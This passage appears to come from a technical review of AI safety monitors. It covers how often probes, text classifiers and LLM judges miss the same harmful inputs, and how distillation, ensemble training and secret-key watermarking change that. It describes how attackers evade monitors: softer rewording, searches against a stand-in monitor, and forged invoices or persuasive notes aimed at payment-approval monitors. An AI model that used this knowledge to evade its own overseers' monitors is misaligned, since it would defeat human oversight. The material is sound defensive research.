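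The reported improvement is uncertain too. The error bars are wide, and the confidence intervals overlap for most settings of the cascade. The error measure also weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so it can fall even if the cascade catches no more attacks. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

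Two other papers support the idea that probes and text monitors complement each other. McKenzie and colleagues sent the probe's most uncertain cases to a language model and averaged the two scores. The combination did better than either monitor alone, even when the language model was a 1-billion-parameter classifier that did worse than the probe. *Activation Monitoring*, an earlier paper, reports that the errors of probes and text classifiers are uncorrelated and recommends using them together. However, McKenzie and colleagues measured the improvement on fixed datasets, where nobody was trying to evade the combination. Later measurements suggest that the errors can overlap a great deal even without an attack.

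### Why separately built monitors fail together

Separately built monitors can fail on the same cases because some cases are harder than others. The same can happen with separately written programs like those Knight and Leveson studied. Eckhardt and Lee modeled this effect, and Littlewood and Miller, whose work Yang cites, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods.

Applied to monitors, let θ_A(x) be the chance that a monitor built by method A misses the harmful input x, and θ_B(x) the same for method B. If two monitors make their mistakes independently on any given input, their joint miss rate is the average of θ_A(x) × θ_B(x) over all harmful inputs, which equals

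m_A × m_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If both monitors are built by the same method, θ_A and θ_B are identical and the covariance is a variance, which can't be negative, so the pair can't do better than if the monitors failed independently. Monitors built by different methods can do better than that if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

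If a method misses 2% of one half of the inputs and 18% of the other half, its average miss rate is 10%. Two monitors built this way would both miss 1% of inputs if their misses were independent. The actual rate is 1.64%, the average of 0.04% and 3.24%. If a second method has the same miss rates with the halves swapped, a pair with one monitor of each kind misses only 0.36%.

A distilled student probably adds less protection than this model predicts. The model assumes that the two monitors' mistakes are independent on any given input, which is unlikely when the student was trained on the teacher's scores. The student can still avoid some of the teacher's mistakes if different inputs are hard for it, for instance because it reads words instead of activations.

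Differences between the two monitors are therefore a reason to measure how often the same input evades both, but they don't show that this never happens. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) makes the same distinction for protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, where redundant barriers are not necessarily independent, and diversity can support independence but doesn't guarantee it.

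### Checks on agents' actions

Yang tested these ideas on systems that check an AI agent's proposed actions before they run. One layer used 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test data included 560 actions that the system should block, none of them adapted to evade the checks.

The rules missed 13.4% of these actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Independence would predict a joint miss rate of 1.4%, and the measured rate was 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% should have missed 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%. By the formula above, that is a φ of 0.43. (These figures count sending an action to a human for review as a catch. When Yang counted it as a miss, the median φ was 0.43 between judges and 0.01 between the rules and a judge.)

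Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. By this measure, any two judges were worth only 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules and one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. The student and teacher in the earlier example, at φ = 0.3, would be worth 1.4. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. A judge from DeepSeek overlapped with the others about as much as judges from the same company overlapped with each other.

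A monitor's accuracy was a poor guide to how much protection it added. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting review as a miss, but they caught nothing that got past three judges. Getting better at catching what the teacher already catches would make a student more useful in a cascade but not in a parallel veto.

The near-zero correlation between rules and judges is encouraging, but Yang found only that the data showed no clear correlation and could not establish that the two were independent. On a set of command-line scripts from another research team, where every layer missed most cases, the overlap between rules and judges was about halfway between the level expected under independence and the maximum possible. A second monitor also adds little protection if it is independent but inaccurate. The rules missed 53% of actions involving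 cloud services and similar systems, which they did not cover well. Someone who knows the rules can also write an action that none of them matches.

### The same number of false alarms

A second monitor nearly always catches something the first misses. But it also adds false alarms of its own, and the provider could instead make the first monitor more sensitive. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared these options using seven monitors: four text classifiers and three that read activations.

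Karne wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, from indirect to blunt, with the same intent at each level. The protected model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them when the wording was softer. These are the most important for a monitor to catch, because the model's own refusal no longer stops them.

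With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, the best single monitor missed 153 of the 344 requests. The best pair, which blocked a request if either monitor flagged it at its own 1% threshold, missed 108 but flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. The best single monitor missed 116 with that many false alarms, so adding the second monitor reduced the misses by 8. When pairs were limited to 1% in total, no pair that blocked on either alarm did better than the best single monitor. Averaging two monitors' scores helped for only one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133. All seven monitors together missed 184, more than the best one alone.

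In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. Karne traces this to explicit wording, which both the text classifiers and the activation monitors treat as a sign of harm. In one text classifier, Karne took the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect requests and added it to the activations for indirect requests that the model had answered. The classifier then flagged 100% of these requests, up from 26%, though their text had not changed.

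This is a reason not to rely on the difference between text and activations for protection. The two probes and the text classifiers received different inputs but learned a similar shortcut. A text-only student trained on the scores of a probe with this weakness would probably learn it too. A provider could find little overlap in what the two monitors miss among explicitly worded requests, then discover that both miss the same indirect ones.

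The model's refusals are another layer of protection, but they tended to fail on the same requests as the monitors. Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. A joint miss rate that includes requests the model would have refused anyway can therefore make a pair of monitors look more useful than it is.

### Monitors that share a source

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) examines which groups of monitors a single attack can fool, rather than how often two monitors fail together. The monitors decided whether an AI agent could pay an invoice. Four small language models each checked the payment against three records separately: the invoice, the company's own vendor record and the vendor's web portal. This gave twelve monitors, each of which read one record and the agent's note explaining the payment.

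Monitors that approved the same fraudulent payment had always read the same record. A forged invoice could fool all four models that read it, but none of the monitors that read a different record. This is partly by design, since a forged invoice can't influence a monitor that never receives it. The explanatory notes are more informative because every monitor read them, and they never reliably persuaded any monitor to approve a fraud. Notes did often persuade monitors to reject correct payments, and these failures occurred across all three records.

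Zanolini therefore proposed a rule that approves a payment if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different records. In a second experiment with new data, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%. Both rules approved 0.1% of frauds. In the first experiment, requiring all twelve monitors to approve had blocked 98.5% of correct payments, most of them under attack. That requirement is a parallel veto with twelve members, so attackers had twelve chances to block a payment.

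The two-record rule still failed the worst-case test that Zanolini had specified in advance. One note caused ten of the twelve monitors to reject most correct payments, and the other two both read the invoice. If the system pays when only those two approve, a forged invoice can get a fraudulent payment through, but if it refuses, the note can block correct payments. No rule for combining the twelve verdicts prevents both failures. Adding a simple program that compares the payment with the vendor record did prevent both for the attacks in the study, because persuasive text doesn't affect such a program.

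Harmful requests to a chatbot usually have no separate record to check, so this solution doesn't transfer directly. But counting sources helps explain what a student and teacher can add to each other. Both depend on the words of the request, because the student reads them and the teacher reads activations that the large model computes from them. For a user who can only change the words, the two monitors share a single source. The activations are a second source, which only the teacher reads. A text-only student therefore gives more reliable extra protection against a model whose activations have drifted than against a user who has found a better way to phrase a request.

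## Making a copy robust or making it fail differently

A provider can make a student more useful by making it harder to evade or by making it miss different inputs than the teacher does, but these aims conflict. If the teacher is robust, so that small changes to an input seldom fool it, a student can become robust by copying it closely. However, a closer copy will probably miss more of the same inputs. Training the student to differ may reduce this overlap, but a student that ignores useful signals in order to differ is easier to evade.

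Less overlap doesn't help if the student misses too much. Suppose a teacher misses 50 of 1,000 harmful inputs, and the provider can choose between two students:

| | Teacher catches | Teacher misses |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful student catches | 875 | 25 |
| Faithful student misses | 75 | 25 |
| Different student catches | 380 | 20 |
| Different student misses | 570 | 30 |

The faithful student misses 100 inputs, and its misses correlate with the teacher's (φ ≈ 0.3). The different student's misses are independent of the teacher's (φ = 0), but it misses 600 inputs. A parallel veto lets through 25 inputs with the faithful student and 30 with the different one. A pure cascade lets through 125 and 620, respectively.

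Independence still helps a lot in a veto, where an independent student would beat the faithful one as long as it missed fewer than half of the inputs. In a cascade, the independent student would have to miss fewer than about 8% to beat the faithful one.

### Distilling robustness

Adversarial distillation trains a student on inputs that an attack has altered. Each round has two steps. An attack first looks for the small change to each training input that moves the student's answer furthest from a target set by the teacher. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its answer on the altered input closer to that target. The full objective is

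minimise, over the student's weights, the average over x of [ max over permitted δ of D(target, s(x + δ)) ]

where δ is the change and D measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities.

Methods differ in the target the student is trained to match. Some use t(x), the teacher's answer to the original input, so the student learns to keep its answer steady when the input is altered but never learns how the teacher responds to the altered input. Others use t(x + δ), the teacher's answer to the altered input, so the student also learns any mistake the teacher makes on it. In this second version, the attack searches for the inputs on which student and teacher disagree most. These inputs set the largest gap in the earlier margin proof, so reducing the disagreement on them should make evasion transfer more reliably from student to teacher.

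The second version also takes much more computation, because the attack has to run the teacher on each candidate change. Lee and Chung found that one such method trained about 14 times more slowly than a method that used t(x). If the teacher were a probe on a very large language model, every candidate rewording would need a pass through that model.

### The most robust teacher was not the best

Lee and Chung used six methods to distill each of 15 robust image classifiers into a small student network. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under a standard set of attacks. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255 and had full access to the student.

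The most robust teacher had a robust accuracy of 73.7%, but its students averaged 43.2%, which is lower than the 46.5% from adversarial training without a teacher. The best students averaged 51.9%, and their teacher's robust accuracy was only 56.9%.

A better predictor was whether attacks on the student affected the teacher in the same way as direct attacks. Let δ_S be the change found by attacking the student and δ_T the change found by attacking the teacher. Lee and Chung call an image transferable if

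D(t(x + δ_S), t(x)) ≥ D(t(x + δ_S), t(x + δ_T))

An image is transferable if the teacher's answer to the student's attack is at least as close to its answer under a direct attack as to its answer on the original image. For students trained with one of the six methods, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.90 between the share of transferable images and the student's robust accuracy. The correlation between the teacher's robust accuracy and the student's is about −0.2.

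In a separate test with a single teacher and training attacks of varying strength, the correlation was 0.94. This is weaker evidence that transfer matters, since stronger training attacks could raise both of the correlated measures for separate reasons.

They trace the poor results to overconfident teachers. If a teacher stays almost certain about an image that fools the student, its output gives the student little more information than the correct label would. Students of two such teachers overfitted, and their accuracy on attacked test images ended 5 to 7 points below its peak. The drop was at most 0.2 points for students of two better teachers.

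Lee and Chung therefore weight each image's loss by the entropy of the teacher's answer to the altered image:

weight = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability the teacher gives to class c. With ten classes, a teacher that gives one class 60% and spreads the rest evenly produces a weight of 1.55. A teacher that gives one class 99.9% produces a weight of 0.01. Entropy is only a rough guide to transferability, with an AUROC of 0.77, but it requires no extra attack on the teacher.

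With two of the overconfident teachers, the student's robust accuracy was 50.3% under the new method, compared with 44.9% and 44.8% under the best earlier method. Much of this gain came from averaging the student's weights over the later part of training, which the earlier methods had not done. When every method used averaging, the best earlier one reached 48.2% with the second teacher, which reduced the gain to about 2 points. The new method was 2.4 points less accurate than that earlier method on unaltered images, but a variant avoided this loss and still reached 49.7% robust accuracy. With a teacher that was already effective, the gain in robust accuracy was only 0.1 points.

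### Does a robust student share more misses?

The correlation might seem to show that a student has to share its teacher's weaknesses to become robust. But "transferable" attacks in this study rarely fooled the teacher. Two of the overconfident teachers correctly classified 98.7% and 99.4% of the images altered to attack their students, although 20% and 15% of such images counted as transferable. More than nine in ten of the transferable attacks must therefore have shifted the teacher's probabilities without changing its answer. (These were training images, which the teachers had probably learned from too, so the teachers may well do worse on new ones.)

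The correlation is better evidence that a student learns robustness more easily from a teacher whose scores respond to the same changes. Whether those changes also evade the teacher depends on its threshold. If a rewording lowers the teacher's score from 0.95 to 0.7, it evades the teacher at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.5.

Making the student more robust could therefore help a cascade but weaken a veto. Suppose adversarial distillation cuts an attack's success rate against the student from 60% to 40%, but raises the transfer rate to the teacher from 5% to 10%. The attack now gets past the first stage of a cascade less often. But the share of attacks that evade both monitors, and so get past a veto, rises from 3% to 4%. No published study has measured this for a pair of monitors.

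### Perpendicular gradients are not enough

Attacks transfer better between models with aligned gradients, so training two models to have perpendicular gradients is one way to make them fail differently. *TRS* (2021), a paper on groups of image classifiers, shows that this works only if the models are also smooth, meaning their gradients change slowly from one input to the next.

Two jagged decision boundaries can lie very close together and still be perpendicular to each other almost everywhere. In that case, a change that pushes an image across one boundary will usually push it across the other, even though the gradients at the starting point point in unrelated directions.

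*TRS* gives an upper bound on the probability that an attack aimed at a particular wrong answer fools both models:

P(both fooled) ≤ (L₁ + L₂) / (ℓ − rB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βr²)

L₁ and L₂ are the models' average losses on ordinary inputs, and ℓ is the lowest loss that either model assigns to the wrong answer before the attack. r is the size of the largest permitted change, no gradient is longer than B, and S is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input. β limits how quickly the gradients can change, so a smaller β means a smoother model. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive.

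For example, take L₁ + L₂ = 0.2, ℓ = 4, r = 0.5, B = 3 and β = 1. With perfectly aligned gradients (S = 1), at most 27% of attacks can fool both models. Perpendicular gradients (S = 0) lower the limit to 17%. But if the models are rougher (β = 4), the limit is 46% even with perpendicular gradients.

*TRS* adds two penalties to training. One is the absolute value of the cosine between the models' gradients. It uses the absolute value because a cosine of −1 would make the models contradict each other. The other is the length of the longest gradients it can find near each training image, which encourages the models to be smooth. The table gives robust accuracy on a ten-class photograph task, against attackers with full access to every network in the group. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

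| Training | One-step attack, changes up to 0.02 | 50-step attack, changes up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| Also short gradients at the training images | 35.8% | 15.7% |
| Also short gradients around the training images | 44.2% | 50.5% |

Training for perpendicular gradients alone looks like the best method if the only test is the weak one-step attack, but the stronger attack fooled the group trained this way every time, even with changes half as large. A provider who trained a student to differ from its teacher and tested it only with a weak search could make the same mistake.

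### Smoothness can increase transfer

A later study, *LOTOS*, made networks smoother by limiting how much each layer could amplify a change in its input. Each network became more robust, but attacks transferred more often between them. A simple bound helps explain the increase in transfer. If each model's loss can change by at most L per unit of distance, a change of size r can widen the difference between two models' average losses by at most 2Lr. As L shrinks, the two models have to respond more alike to any attack of that size.

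This is consistent with the bound in *TRS*, which describes the effect of smoothness when the cosine between gradients stays fixed. But smoothing can also make the models more similar unless training counteracts it. *LOTOS* does this by finding the directions that a layer of one network amplifies most, then penalising the corresponding layer of another network for amplifying them too.

The networks trained this way were individually less robust than networks that were only smoothed, but they did slightly better as a group. Groups of three reached a robust accuracy of 36.3%, compared with 35.2% for smoothed groups and 30.3% for ordinary ones. A group trained with the earlier penalties from *TRS* reached 30.8%, hardly better than the ordinary group. Using both methods together gave 41.5%.

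The advantage grew with the size of the group. In a related test, robust accuracy was 16.1% for a single ordinary network, 16.4% for three and 17.0% for nine, so adding networks trained in the same way barely helped. With the new method, accuracy rose from 32.2% for three networks to 45.1% for nine. However, all these attacks came from separately trained networks and were not designed to defeat the new training method.

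A distilled monitor would be harder to train this way. Both methods train all the networks together, but a provider is unlikely to retrain its large language model to make a small student more useful. Only the student would be trained to differ, and distillation would work against this by pulling its scores towards the teacher's.

### Different inputs, layers and training data

A simpler approach is to design the monitors to differ. The best evidence is for combining monitors that read different inputs, such as a probe and a text classifier at Anthropic, or rules and language-model judges in Yang's study. But neither study measured the overlap on inputs adapted to evade the pair.

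Defences that read different layers of the same model have done badly against informed attackers. In the experiments by Alotaibi and colleagues, a search against two probes at once succeeded about as often as a search against the better probe alone. Another defence, for image classifiers, randomly altered the image at several resolutions and combined predictions from the network's inner layers. It looked strong at first, but the first version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) reports that attacks adapted to it cut its accuracy on a ten-class task from 62% to 4%. A second layer may be more useful against the drift that Wong and colleagues found during training.

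Changing the training data or labels can also reduce transfer. Zhang and colleagues tried blending pairs of images, pasting part of one image into another, blanking out patches and softening the labels. All four made the surrogate's gradients less similar to the target's, and attacks transferred less. However, the first three also mostly made the surrogate less smooth on one of the two datasets, so some of the drop may have occurred because attacks were harder to search for, not because the two models had different weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues also did not adapt the attacks to these changes. Gorbett and colleagues found that training language model probes on separate halves of the data barely reduced the overlap in their mistakes.

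### A monitor with a secret key

An attacker can approximate the provider's probe by training their own on public data. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, try to prevent this by making the monitor depend on a secret.

Aremu and colleagues use a secret key to generate a random direction in the activations of a language model, Qwen2.5-7B. They then fine-tune the model so that its activations move towards this direction when it writes a harmful response and away from it when it writes a harmless one. A penalty discourages the model from changing what it writes. The monitor averages the cosine between the activations and the secret direction over the response, giving later tokens more weight. They describe this as distilling a text-based monitor into the model's activations, so the keyed monitor is a kind of student.

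They assume that the attacker knows the base model, the method and how the provider generates keys, has unlimited computing power, and can send the deployed model any number of prompts. The attacker doesn't know the key and never finds out whether the monitor raised an alarm, but can still build a stand-in monitor and search for prompts that draw out a harmful response without setting off the stand-in.

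The table shows the share of harmful responses that each monitor missed at a 1% false-positive rate. The stand-in for both text monitors was a smaller, 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model. The stand-in for the ordinary probe was another probe, trained independently, and the stand-in for the keyed monitor was a monitor with a different key.

| Monitor | Reads | Search that ignored monitors | Search against a stand-in |
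|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | Text | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | Text | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | Activations | 75% | 93% |
| Keyed monitor | Activations | 68% | 37% |

The result for the ordinary probe is unusually direct evidence that evasion carries over between related activation monitors. Attacking one probe raised the evasion rate against another by 18 points compared with a search that ignored monitors. The Qwen3Guard result shows why that comparison is necessary. Responses that evaded the smaller model also evaded the larger one 79% of the time, but this does not by itself show transfer, because the larger model missed even more of the responses when the search had ignored monitors.

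Prompts that evaded the keyed monitor under one key also evaded it under another 37% of the time on average, ranging from 24% to 59% depending on the keys. Aremu and colleagues also required prompts to evade four monitors with different keys. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates did, and 6 of those 16 (38%) also evaded a fifth monitor. Attacking several keys at once therefore gave no visible advantage against a new one, though the confidence interval for the 38% runs from 18% to 61%.

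The fall from 68% to 37% is harder to explain. If evading one key didn't help evade another, searching against the wrong key should have given the attacker no advantage, but it shouldn't have made the attack less successful. The two searches selected different prompts, which may account for some of the gap. In any case, an attacker could go back to the ordinary search. Across all the attacks in the study, the highest miss rate was 68% for the keyed monitor and between 88% and 93% for the other three. The key therefore helped against an attacker who knew about it, but less than the last column suggests.

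The keyed monitor also missed between 34% and 68% of harmful responses under four kinds of attack that weren't designed to evade it. Aremu and colleagues think that some responses produce a weak signal under any key, so keeping the key secret can't fix the problem. Fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on six of seven benchmarks, by up to 2.2 points. The researchers did not test attackers who can query the monitor, and a provider that visibly blocks flagged responses would give attackers some of that access.

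The key would add little protection behind a text-only student in a cascade, because an attacker who evades the student never reaches the keyed monitor. Distilling the student from the keyed monitor could also weaken the key's protection, because the student would learn from scores that depend on the key, including which harmful responses get low scores under it. An attacker who obtained the student could then use it to search for evasions without knowing the key, but nobody has measured how much this would help.
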